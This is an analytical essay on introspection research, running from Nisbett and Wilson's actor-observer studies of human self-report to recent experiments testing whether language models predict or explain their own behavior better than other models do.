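Nisbett and Wilson called what people can know about their own minds "content", and distinguished it from the "process" that produces it. They argued that knowledge of content explains why a person sometimes understands himself better than an observer does. For example, a man who knows that he hates being slapped on the back by strangers can explain his irritation when it happens, while an observer may not be able to.

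This explanation makes it hard to see what would count as access to a process. People whose reports are no more accurate than an observer's have shown no access, and even more accurate reports may only reflect knowledge of more content. Smith and Miller objected that the 1977 paper never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. As MacCoun summarizes their complaint, "content" could come to mean whatever people report accurately and "process" whatever they don't.

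Peter White added in 1980 that every process can be divided into smaller ones without end, so there is no natural place to draw the line between content and process. Wilson later agreed that the distinction was "not very tenable". In *Strangers to Ourselves*, he gives the example of a song that reminds him of dropping his lunch out of a school window and nearly hitting a teacher. The teacher was also the wrestling coach, so he thinks of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and then of Jesse Ventura, the governor of Minnesota. Each thought is a content, but the sequence could also be called the process that led from the song to Ventura.

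In 1980 Nisbett and Lee Ross tried to avoid the problem by asking more specifically whether a person knows that a particular response depended on a particular stimulus, however many steps lie between them. An experimenter can test this without defining "process". But the question is about causes, and someone might know many of the intermediate steps and still get the answer wrong.

In 1987, White judged the original proposal "at present untestable", a verdict Johansson and colleagues quote. He argued that nobody could establish how much introspective access had contributed to a report, or assume a simple relationship between access and accuracy. The remaining hypothesis was that information about what happens in the mind between stimulus and response does not make causal reports much more accurate. Tests of this hypothesis had been inconclusive, and he expected refining them to be "an empty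 methodological exercise".

White was right about the designs then in use, but he seems too pessimistic about what better ones could do. Johansson and colleagues thought so too, and saw the stalled debate as a reason to design new experiments. Experimenters can't infer access directly from accuracy, but they can change one part of the procedure at a time, such as the delay before a question, and see whether the reports change.

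### The narrower claim of 2002

Wilson abandoned the claim that introspection never explains a correct report. In *Strangers to Ourselves* he distinguishes the conscious self from the "adaptive unconscious", the mental processing outside awareness that produces many of our judgments, feelings and actions. He still thinks people have to infer the cause of a response that comes from the adaptive unconscious, as he and Nisbett argued in 1977. But he says people have privileged access to the cause when a response comes from conscious thought, and that the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases".

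This claim is more believable, but it requires a way to tell the two kinds of response apart. Wilson imagines a customer who orders a chicken sandwich and explains that she wanted something a little healthier than her usual burger. Her choice seems to come from conscious thought, since she did think this before ordering, but she may have thought it only because she had passed a very overweight person earlier that day, and she may be unaware of that influence. Wilson also mentions a more unsettling possibility, from the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, that an unconscious intention produced both the thought and the order. In that case, she would be reporting her thought correctly but would be wrong that it made her choose the chicken.

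If researchers judge whether a response was conscious by whether the person explained it correctly, the revised claim is as circular as the original and just as hard to refute. They need other evidence of which thoughts affected the choice, for example from an experiment that changes what the customer thinks about before she orders.

### The causes of a decision and the deciding

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025) argues that skeptics confuse a decision with its causes. It also argues that they confuse introspection about a decision with other activities, such as reasoning about the decision or remembering it. A shopper who answers an interviewer after choosing may be reasoning or remembering, in which case her mistakes would be errors of reasoning or memory.

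The point about causes is somewhat persuasive. Shoppers said they had chosen a pair of stockings for its knit, sheerness or elasticity. The pairs were identical, but one could still have felt sheerer to a shopper. If she chose it for that reason, she correctly described how she decided, even if it felt sheerer only because it was the last pair.

Sandis similarly distinguishes a person's reason for acting from the background factors that explain why she took it to be a reason, such as her upbringing or a past trauma. In one of his examples, Professor Moody's moods influence how he grades essays, but he believes he grades purely on merit. Moody is wrong about his grading in general, but when he says he marked an essay down for its weak argument, he may still be giving his true reason, even if he would have forgiven the same argument on a better day.

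The shoppers' answers divide in the same way. "I chose it because it was sheerer" may be an honest account of the deciding, but "Position had nothing to do with it" is a claim about causes, and for many of them it was probably wrong. The 2025 article can treat this second answer as outside the scope of introspection. But then introspection can't tell people whether they would have chosen differently if some detail had been different, which is often what they most want to know about a decision, and that conclusion fits Nisbett and Wilson's view.

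The stocking study also does not show that shoppers knew how they had decided, because nobody had an independent record of what each shopper felt or compared to check against. The article's argument removes a piece of evidence against this kind of access but adds none for it.

### Which step each design isolates

The six steps also apply to language models, with some changes. The state is a pattern in the model's activations, and the context window partly serves as memory. A model has no embarrassment, but fine-tuning can teach it a standard answer to questions about itself, which it may give whatever its activations contain. Researchers have used several designs to separate these possibilities, each aimed at particular steps.

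| Design | What it tries to isolate |
|---|---|
| Calculating each person's or model's decision weights | Whether the reported influence occurred, and how strong it was |
| Comparing people with observers, or models with other models | Access, as opposed to a theory or evidence that others share |
| Asking during a task as well as after it | Memory |
| Reading or altering a model's activations | Whether the state occurred, and whether the report depends on it |
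| Measuring detection separately from the tendency to say yes | Willingness to report |

None of these designs deals directly with how a person or model understands the question, or whether they have words for the answer. An experimenter can reword the question or offer a fixed set of answers, but changes that make the right answer easier to express may also make it easier to guess.

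## People compared with observers

A person's correct report of why she acted as she did may come from introspection or from a causal theory. A simple way to investigate is to ask an observer who has only outside evidence to explain the same actions. If the observer gives the same explanations and is right just as often, the person's accuracy is no reason to think that she has a private source of information.

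The argument is older than the 1977 paper. *The Effects of Salient and Non-Salient Stimuli on Subjects' Self Report* (O'Hara, 1986) describes how Bem applied it to an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. Participants did a boring task and were then paid $1 or $20 to tell other people it was interesting. Those who got $20 thought no better of the task than people who got nothing, but those who got $1 came to believe it was interesting. Festinger argued that $1 was too little to justify saying something they didn't believe, so they changed their minds to relieve their discomfort.

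Bem thought participants were interpreting their own behavior as an onlooker would. An onlooker who knows that someone was paid $20 to praise a dull task will assume the person said it for the money, but if the payment was only $1, the onlooker will assume the person meant it. Bem concluded that when people's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are "functionally in the same position as an outside observer".

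Nisbett and Wilson adopted Bem's principle that if actors' reports don't differ from observers' reports, nobody needs to assume that the actors draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge". This argument from simplicity removes a reason to believe in a private source, but it isn't evidence that there is none. Nisbett and Wilson went further and thought it clear that actors and observers used similar sources.

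Their best evidence is that observers made the same mistakes as actors. When Latané and Darley described their bystander experiments to people who had not taken part, they too said that other witnesses would not affect them or anyone else. People who had read the shortened Updike scene predicted that the missing passages would have increased its impact, which was very close to what people who had read the passages mistakenly reported. In the word-pair study, observers judged how likely each pair was to produce its target word. Their judgments correlated positively with the actors' reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual effects.

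Shared mistakes are more informative than shared right answers. If two students give the same right answer in an exam, each may know it, but if they give the same odd wrong answer, they probably got it from the same place. If actors had been using private information, they should have disagreed with observers wherever the common theory was wrong. They mostly didn't, so they were probably relying on the theory. They may still have had private information that they didn't use, since Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people search their memories when asked for their reasons.

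Adair and Spinner objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the test is confounded if similar answers from participants and observers are taken as evidence against access. Psychologists also use such observers to look for demand characteristics. They describe an experiment to people who won't take part and ask how they would respond. If the answers match those of the real participants, the participants may have worked out what the experimenter expected. In the Updike study, a question about a vivid passage could suggest the same answer to people whether or not they had read it. Matching answers might then show only that the question was leading.

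### The job applicant

Nisbett and Bellows made the most direct comparison, in the experiment where women judged an applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The participants read a long portfolio about the applicant, which included a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview. The portfolio either did or did not mention that she was attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The experimenters also told some participants that they would meet her, and others that they would meet a different applicant.

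The participants rated how much they liked the woman, how intelligent she was, and how sympathetic and flexible she would be with clients. They then reported, on seven-point scales, how much each detail had raised or lowered each rating. The observers had only a summary of each detail, without ever seeing a portfolio, and said, for example, how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite attractive.

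To measure the effect of a detail, the researchers subtracted the average rating without it from the average rating with it. For each judgment they had five actual effects, five average reports from actors and five average predictions from observers, and they calculated the correlations between these sets. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

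| Judgment | Actors' reports with observers' predictions | Actors' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The observers' predictions about intelligence correlated .98 with the actual effects, so the observers were at least as accurate as the actors. Nisbett and Wilson report that the observers were about as accurate as the actors on the other judgments too. They considered this "the strongest possible support" for their view.

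The intelligence judgment is no evidence against access, because even an actor with perfect access could have beaten the observers' .98 by only .02, which an experiment of this size could not detect. The other three judgments are better tests because the observers did badly on them, so the actors could have done much better.

But all these correlations rest on only five pairs of numbers. Suppose the five details are a sample of the many that could affect such a judgment. A standard way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a value z, which has a known standard error, and then convert the limits back. For r = .14:

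z = ½ ln((1 + .14) ÷ (1 − .14)) ≈ 0.14

standard error = 1 ÷ √(5 − 3) ≈ 0.71

95% interval for z = 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or about −1.25 to 1.53

95% interval for r = about −.85 to .91

So the result for sympathy is compatible both with excellent knowledge of which details mattered and with reports that were almost the reverse of the truth. The same calculation gives an interval of about −.35 to .98 for the correlation of .77 between actors and observers. High agreement on all four judgments is stronger evidence than any one of these correlations, but the judgments are not independent, because the same people rated the same five details each time. The experiment makes it plausible that actors and observers shared causal theories, but it is much too small to show that they were equally accurate.

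### What averages hide

Nisbett and Bellows also compared group averages, a problem that a larger sample of details would not have solved. Suppose Anna likes outgoing people 2 points more than shy people, while Ben likes them 2 points less. On average, outgoingness has no effect on their ratings. If each of them knows their own preference, Anna reports an effect of +2 and Ben reports −2, so their average report is 0, which is correct. If they both have it backwards, Anna reports −2 and Ben reports +2, and their average report is still 0. We therefore can't tell from the average whether they know their own preferences perfectly or have them completely wrong. An observer who thinks outgoingness makes no difference would also match the average, even though he is wrong about both of them.

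Real preferences can behave like this. In his own experiment, MacCoun asked people how much they would like various fictitious individuals, some liberal and some conservative. On average, people preferred one group to the other by only about 0.2 points on a nine-point scale, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But the variances he reports imply that the effect of politics had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between people, and that it varied more than the effect of any other trait he tested. Some of this variation is noise, but probably not most of it, since the standard deviation for the effect of gender was only about 0.4. Politics evidently mattered to many people, but in different directions, so an observer who predicted "no effect" would have been badly wrong about many of them despite being nearly right about the average.

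Smith and Miller argued that several studies by Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests. They obtained the data from the job applicant experiment and, according to MacCoun, compared each woman's ratings with her own reports. Women who said a detail had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on that item. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller called them "clear evidence" of access.

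The reanalysis shows that individual women's reports contained information that the averages had hidden, but it is weaker evidence of introspective access. Each woman had met only one version of each detail, so nobody could measure how much that detail had changed her own rating. She also knew what rating she had given. If she remembered liking the applicant a lot, she could have inferred that the superb credentials must have helped, and if she remembered a lukewarm rating, she could have inferred that they hadn't. This alone could produce a small correlation between ratings and reports. The observers couldn't make the same inference because they hadn't seen the ratings.

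### The same person, a week later

In White's 1980 experiment with 32 fictitious people, the comparison group was the participants who reported a week after making their judgments. White assumed that by then they would have forgotten how they made the judgments but would still have their causal theories.

Comparing immediate reports with reports made a week later is a clever control because people still know their own habits and general preferences after a week, which a stranger would not. If the immediate reports are better, long-standing self-knowledge can't be the reason. But in a week people also forget evidence that an observer could have used. A participant who reports at once may remember giving high ratings to most of the attractive people, which an onlooker could also have noticed.

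Other studies also cast doubt on White's finding that the immediate reports were more accurate about three of the traits. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed his data and found no evidence that remembering the process had made reports more accurate. It also questioned his design and ran a modified version of the experiment with 51 undergraduates, again without finding the advantage. MacCoun had made a similar comparison in 1983 and found only a small, unreliable difference.

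### Parents, strangers and moods

Wright and Rip found the clearest advantage for actors in 1981. In MacCoun's account, 140 high school juniors and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges that differed in five features. Each family member then rated how desirable each version of each feature had been in their own ranking, and estimated the other two's ratings. People's own ratings were significantly more accurate than their relatives' estimates, and explained 40% more of the variance.

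Parents are much better informed than the observers in the job applicant experiment. They have watched their child make choices for years, and these parents had just done the same task. But MacCoun doesn't say whether they saw their child's ranking. The child had just produced it and could probably remember part of it. A student who recalls putting several small colleges near the top can work out that size mattered to her. She may also have read brochures, visited campuses and talked to friends without telling her parents. Any of this could give her an advantage over them without introspection.

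In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some participants to rely heavily on features that people otherwise tended to ignore. These participants described their judgments less accurately than participants who had relied on features people think should matter. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this, since a causal theory is least useful when the real influence is unusual. But participants who were asked to recall their judgments accurately still did better than observers. Causal theories seem to have affected the reports, but they don't explain all of the participants' accuracy.

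Studies of everyday moods gave the opposite result. MacCoun reports that Weiss and Brown also questioned observers, whose answers were almost identical to the inaccurate ones given by the women who had kept mood diaries. He does not say what the observers knew about the women, but the close match suggests that both groups relied on common beliefs about moods.

MacCoun pointed out that the women in this study reported causes, but the diaries could only show which factors went along with good and bad moods. Someone who is in a better mood on Saturdays because she sees her friends might correctly deny that the day itself cheers her up. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982), in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood*, avoided the problem by asking which factors predicted mood rather than which caused it. MacCoun reports that they got the same result, again by analyzing each person separately.

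Unlike the job applicant experiment, these studies can't have missed people's self-knowledge by averaging across participants. But Wright and Rip's participants described a judgment they had just made, so the longer delay in the diary study may explain the conflict here too.

Kraut and Lewis did more than compare two groups: they tried to subtract the contribution of shared theories. According to MacCoun, they warned participants in advance that they would have to report what had influenced their judgments of other people. Reported and actual influences correlated .42. Naive observers, who had only general expectations to go on, estimated how much each factor would influence such judgments. When Kraut and Lewis removed the part of the correlation that these expectations could explain, it fell to .15.

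The observers' expectations don't have to be very accurate to produce such a drop. If they correlated .56 with the actors' reports and also .56 with the actual influences, the remaining correlation would be:

(.42 − .56 × .56) ÷ (1 − .56 × .56) ≈ .15

So others could have predicted most of what these people seemed to know about themselves. The remaining correlation was small but reliable. It could come from introspection or from ordinary private knowledge, such as remembering that one has usually got on badly with very quiet people. It might even come from shared theories, because a few observers' ratings are an imperfect measure of what people in general believe, so controlling for them doesn't fully remove the influence of those beliefs.

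### Observers who saw every judgment

MacCoun tried to give observers the evidence they had lacked in earlier experiments. His participants read 32 short descriptions of people, covering every combination of five traits: gender, intelligence, attractiveness, extraversion and politics. They rated how much they would like each person, and later rated how much each trait had influenced them. MacCoun scored each participant's accuracy by calculating how strongly each trait was related to their liking ratings, then correlating these five values with the five influences they reported.

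He paired each observer with one actor. The observer read the actor's instructions, looked at the same cards in the same order, and listened to a recording of the actor announcing each rating. The observer then estimated how much each trait had influenced that actor. An observer could therefore notice, for example, that the actor always gave extraverts high ratings. An actor could also notice this about herself without introspection.

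Average accuracy was about .37 for actors who reported immediately, .33 for actors who reported a week later and .34 for observers. MacCoun had told some actors to pay careful attention to how they formed their judgments, since they would have to explain it later. Their average was .47, but the observers paired with them scored .48. None of the differences he had planned to test was reliable.

MacCoun concluded that he had not shown introspection to add anything. This is fair, but his experiment was too imprecise to show that it adds nothing. Each person's accuracy score was a correlation over only five traits, so it was very noisy, and the scores had a standard deviation of about .43. With 53 actors reporting immediately and 43 observers, the difference of .03 between their average scores has a margin of error of about .18. Even if actors had a true advantage of .2, which would be large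 compared with an average accuracy of .35, the experiment might well have missed it.

The traits also made it easy for everyone to do fairly well. Predictably, people liked attractive individuals and extraverts about a point more, on average, than unattractive individuals and introverts. Actors who reported after a week had probably forgotten most of the individual ratings, yet their causal theories were apparently enough to make them almost as accurate as the others. MacCoun recommended that future experiments use influences with counterintuitive effects, so that people relying on the usual theories would answer incorrectly.

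He also noticed that observers might use introspection themselves. An observer who reads about an attractive extravert may notice what caused her own reaction and assume that the actor reacted in the same way. MacCoun's participants were all psychology students and probably had fairly similar preferences, so this assumption would often be correct. An actor and an observer could then give equally accurate reports because both had access to their own reactions.

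The observers in the job applicant experiment might also have imagined their reactions when they said how each detail would affect their own judgment. But they were wrong about three of the four judgments, so any reactions they imagined were probably unlike the real ones. The actors gave much the same wrong answers, even though they had read a portfolio.

It can also be hard to ensure that observers use the evidence they are given. O'Hara tested 60 people, in pairs, on learning strings of letters that varied in color and arrangement. Some participants learned the strings while others observed, and both then judged how much color and arrangement had helped. O'Hara expected learners and observers to give similar answers, but the results did not support this. It was unclear whether the observers had watched the learners as intended, so the experiment couldn't show whether the learners knew anything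 that an attentive observer would have missed.

### When a tie or a win is informative

Actors may have introspective access even when they are only as accurate as observers, because observers with a good causal theory can also be accurate. This is clearest for judgments of intelligence, where observers were so accurate that introspection could hardly have improved on them. Most people know that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent, so an observer would have matched a woman's report by common sense even if she had noticed the credentials raising her opinion as she read.

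A tie between actors and observers is more informative when observers do badly, because introspection then has room to improve accuracy. It is more informative still when actors make the same unusual mistakes as observers, because the actors' reports then probably did not draw on any private information, whether or not they had it. The studies of mood and the three less accurate judgments of the job applicant are therefore better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson than the almost perfect match on intelligence.

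An actor can explain their own behavior more accurately than an observer without any introspective access, if the actor has more outside evidence. Nisbett and Wilson's party-goer, for example, knows who his enemies are, while a stranger doesn't. People usually know far more than this about themselves. A student choosing a college may remember being homesick at a large summer camp and use this to explain her preference for small colleges, just as a biographer would. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to tell the observer about the summer camp and any similar facts about her past.

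A matched observer needs the same description of the situation as the actor, the actor's judgments, and the relevant parts of the actor's history. The parents in Wright and Rip's study knew much of their child's history but apparently hadn't seen the rankings. The observers in MacCoun's study had seen all the ratings but knew nothing about the person who gave them. A parent who had watched every choice would have been a stronger comparison than either, but even parents don't know everything their child has done. A matched observer is easier to arrange with language models, because an experimenter can train one model on a record of another model's answers.

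An experiment can also give observers too much information. Some of MacCoun's actors thought aloud, and their observers heard the recordings. If an actor said "she sounds shy, so I don't think I'd like her", the observer could repeat this as the explanation. A tie would then not show whether the actor had introspected, because the observer might be repeating what the actor had learned by introspection. Observers should have all the evidence available to others, except the reports that the experiment is meant to test.

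### Why the research stalled

By 1988, when White reviewed the debate, ten years of experiments had produced what Johansson and colleagues call "multiple layers of inconclusiveness". They list the studies by Wright and Rip and by Kraut and Lewis, and a 1986 study by Gavanski and Hoffman, among the work showing how hard it is to separate the possible influences on a report in such comparisons.

Researchers understandably lost patience, because either result could be disputed. When actors were more accurate than observers, a skeptic could point to outside evidence that the observers lacked. When the two groups were equally accurate, a defender of introspection could reply that the causal theories were too good or the experiment too small. Giving observers more information could answer the skeptic, but it also made it easier for them to draw on the actor's introspection or their own. Psychologists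 and philosophers then began a wider debate about whether people understand others by applying a theory or by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Johansson and colleagues note that this debate made the observers' answers even harder to interpret.

Johansson and colleagues think Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper may be partly to blame. It offered a ready-made method and a complete theory of where self-reports come from, so critics spent their effort improving the same comparison. Nisbett and Wilson also suspected that every introspective report was partly made up, and nobody had an agreed example of a genuine one to compare it with.

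Many of these experiments asked about only four or five factors, which made each person's accuracy score very imprecise. More factors and more judgments per person could have revealed smaller differences between people and observers. Testing unusual influences would have made general causal theories less useful for guessing the answers. Some recent studies have returned to this comparison and found that people described their choices better than informed observers did.

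## Models compared with other models

Many of the comparisons between people were weakened because the actor and the observer had unequal evidence. When the actor is a language model, researchers can train the observer on thousands of the actor's answers, so that both models have the same examples to learn from.

Using models also reduces two other problems with the human studies, their reliance on single trials and on group averages. A researcher can run a model on both versions of a prompt as often as necessary, in separate conversations, so that it has no access to one when answering the other. With thousands of trials per model, researchers can check each model's reports against its own behavior.

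### Training one model to predict another

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models hypothetical questions about their own replies. A question might quote the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and ask what the second character of the model's reply would be if it continued the sentence. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked about a property of the reply because a model asked for the reply itself could ignore the hypothetical and continue the sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave the model the same words in a separate conversation to see what it wrote.

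The comparison had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned model A on about 30,000 of these questions, using A's own behavior to supply the correct answers.
2. They recorded how A behaved after this training, and fine-tuned model B on the same number and mix of questions about A.
3. Both models predicted A's behavior on new kinds of prompts.

The training prompts included Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and colors, science questions, and choices about wealth and power. The test prompts included story sentences, lists of animals, and choices between short-term and long-term gains. Models predicted the same properties in both sets, so a model had practiced predicting the second character of its answer, but not for lists of animals.

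Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability can't explain the gap. More data did not close it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. When the task was to predict GPT-4o's behavior, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

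The models also learned something about how often they would give different replies, although each training answer came only from the model's most likely reply. When Binder and colleagues asked Llama for the second character of the animal it would name, the probabilities it gave to different characters were close to how often those characters occurred in its replies. The average error was 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the model trained to predict Llama. Llama had no such advantage on two of the four properties the researchers examined this way, including whether its choice would fit an ethical description.

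The two models' evidence was not quite equal. Binder and colleagues define introspection as knowledge that a stronger model would lack even if it had all of the first model's training data. This would be hard to arrange, and B got only examples of A's behavior. Binder and colleagues assumed that these examples were about as useful for the task as the training data. This seems reasonable, since that data would be a very indirect guide to which animal A names next.

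### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its own behavior by self-simulation. To predict the second character of its reply, it would work out the reply internally and then find that character, all before producing any text. A different model trained on the same examples could not predict the first model's reply this way, because it would be working out its own reply instead.

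They did not test this mechanism directly, but it fits what the models failed to predict. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. To simulate a film review, a model would have to work out many words in advance, while a one-word reply requires only one or two steps.

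The training also had little effect on other kinds of self-knowledge. In a test of what models know about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o improved from 26% to 41% on a task about predicting its own tokens, which closely resembled the training, but it did not improve consistently on the other tasks.

Binder and colleagues found another failure when they trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. This tie is fairly informative because GPT-4o still missed almost a quarter of the cases, so Llama had room to do better.

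If the self-simulation account is correct, the successes demonstrate a limited kind of self-knowledge, which Lindsey would call self-modeling. A person can find out whether a joke would make her laugh by telling it to herself, without learning why it is funny. Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know the results of their mental processes. A model that works out "Fuji" and reports the "u" also has access to a result, but need not have access to the process that produced it.

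A model's ability to predict its own replies is also of little practical use, as Binder and colleagues admit, because anyone who can run the model can give it the sentence and read the reply. For a one-word reply, this takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question and is far more reliable. The strict definition compares a self-report with every method outsiders could use with a similar amount of computation, so these predictions would not count as introspection if outsiders can run the model.

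### Similar models predict each other

An observer can also use self-simulation, as MacCoun's observers may have done by imagining their own reactions. A model could predict another model in the same way, and would do best if the two were nearly identical. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behavior might then be due only to differences between the two models.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, before they wrote the paper with Lederman that proposed the strict definition. They argue that a model must predict itself better than similarity alone would lead us to expect. Suppose a model's reports correlate .20 with its own behavior and .10 with the behavior of an unrelated model. This difference does not show privileged access if the reports also correlate .20 with the behavior of a near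 twin, which differs only in the random numbers its training started from.

They tested 21 openly available models without any fine-tuning. In the first experiment, each model compared pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

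direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, they asked models questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. They averaged over both orders of the sentences in case a model favored whichever came first. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own.

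Song, Mahowald and Hu measured similarity between models in two ways. They sorted pairs by how closely related the models were, ranging from a model paired with itself, to copies trained from different random starting points, to models with nothing important in common. They also calculated how strongly the two models' direct preferences correlated, which doesn't require knowing how the models were built. They tested for introspection by checking whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than either kind of similarity would predict.

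The models tested by Song, Mahowald and Hu answered grammar questions well, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25. It was about .03 higher than the correlation with unrelated models' probabilities, a significant difference, but no higher than the correlation with those of closer relatives. After adjusting for how similar two models' probabilities were, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. This result may depend on their assumption that the correlation rises linearly with similarity, since a model paired with itself always has the maximum similarity. The comparison with nearly identical models doesn't rely on this assumption, and it also showed no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

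They got the same result in a second experiment, where the models chose the better of two words to continue a passage. Some passages were nonsense or random strings of words, so there was no right answer that all models could agree on. The result also held when they analyzed only the largest models.

The similarity objection is right about method, but these experiments are a weak test of what models can learn to report. They used no training, and the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves poorly before training. The prompts were also about English, not about the model. A model that has learned a grammar rule could correctly say that "The cats sleeps" is bad English without consulting its own probabilities, just as a stockbroker can state which factors should matter without introspecting. The experiments do show that researchers can't treat a model's judgments about grammar as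 reports of the probabilities it uses to write.

### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison on sampling temperature, to check Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model that judges from its own writing whether its temperature is high or low. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. They repeated this at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2.

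Every model nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever its actual temperature setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. These answers seem to reflect a causal theory that high temperatures produce strange writing, which is generally true but misleading when the user has asked for strangeness. Nisbett and Wilson's participants made the same kind of error when a plausible cause was present but had no effect.

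In a second experiment, models acted as observers, judging the temperature used to generate sentences that they or other models had written. They saw only the prompt and the sentence. The observers did no better than chance, and neither did models reflecting on sentences they had just written. Since the observers had learned nothing useful from the text, a model with private information could easily have beaten them.

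However, temperature is unusually hard for a model to introspect on. The system applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so it affects the model's later activations only through the words the system picks. A model might still detect that many words in its sentence were ones it had given a low probability, and it could do this more easily for its own text than for another model's. These four models showed no sign of doing so, but their failure is only weak evidence about whether models can introspect on states that are present in their activations.

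### Training models to explain their own computations

The best evidence for an advantage in newer work comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to answer three kinds of questions about a target model:

- what kind of text activates a given feature, which is a pattern in the target's activations that responds to particular content, such as city names
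- how the target's output would change if an experimenter replaced some of its activations with activations from a different sentence
- whether and how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: A" were missing

They got the correct answers by experiment. For the hint questions, for instance, they ran the target with and without the hint. They then trained both the target's own model and a different model on these answers. When the target was Qwen3-8B, the percentages of fully correct explanations were:

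| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

When Llama was the target, it explained replaced activations better than Qwen did, so the result does not depend on Qwen being the better learner overall. The untrained scores are so low that nobody would have found this ability by just asking the model. Fine-tuning is a kind of coaching, and Nisbett and Wilson thought a full test of human introspection might require coaching people first.

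The similarity objection matters most for the feature questions, because Li and colleagues also trained close relatives of the target. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features. On the same features, an earlier version of the model scored 77.0, a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1, and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-following version scored 57, well above Gemma's own 43. Explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's.

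A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored only 63.9 on the same features. Its activations have a different format, so it needed a translation step to read the target's. When Li and colleagues trained this translation beforehand, the score rose to 74.1. Much of the larger model's disadvantage therefore came from difficulty reading the target's activations.

Li and colleagues call all three results privileged access. For features, "family access" might be a better description, since a model had no advantage over other models in its family. Li and colleagues did not compare closely related models on the other two tasks, so the large gap on the hints task might also shrink if the observer were very similar to the model it observed.

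### Explanations that help a third party

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what it will do. A model might judge that an employee is likely to quit, and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's verdict on a similar employee, both with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

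normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because they add 9 of a possible 30 points. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

A plausible explanation from any source might help the predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same verdict. Self-explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of factors, including low pay. When the employee had more education and had been at the company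 longer, the two models gave different verdicts. All five predictors got the new verdict right with the model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

The difference is consistent but small. Without explanations, predictors were right a little over two thirds of the time, so an extra gain of 1.7 to 4.3 points amounts to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred. Some of the difference might come from models drawing on reasoning they wrote out before giving a verdict. But the Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning, also had an advantage, and so did Claude and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

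The comparison is also less strict than in *Looking Inward*, because the other model was explaining its own verdict, which happened to be the same, and had not studied the first model. If two shoppers choose the same coat, one for warmth and the other for its color, each one's explanation will predict her own next purchase better than the other's would. This suggests that the explanations reflect something specific to each shopper, but a friend who had watched one of them shop for years might explain her choice equally well. Mayne and colleagues also took the replacement explanations only from other model families, which left out the similar models that would have been hardest to beat.

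### Claims about what would change an answer

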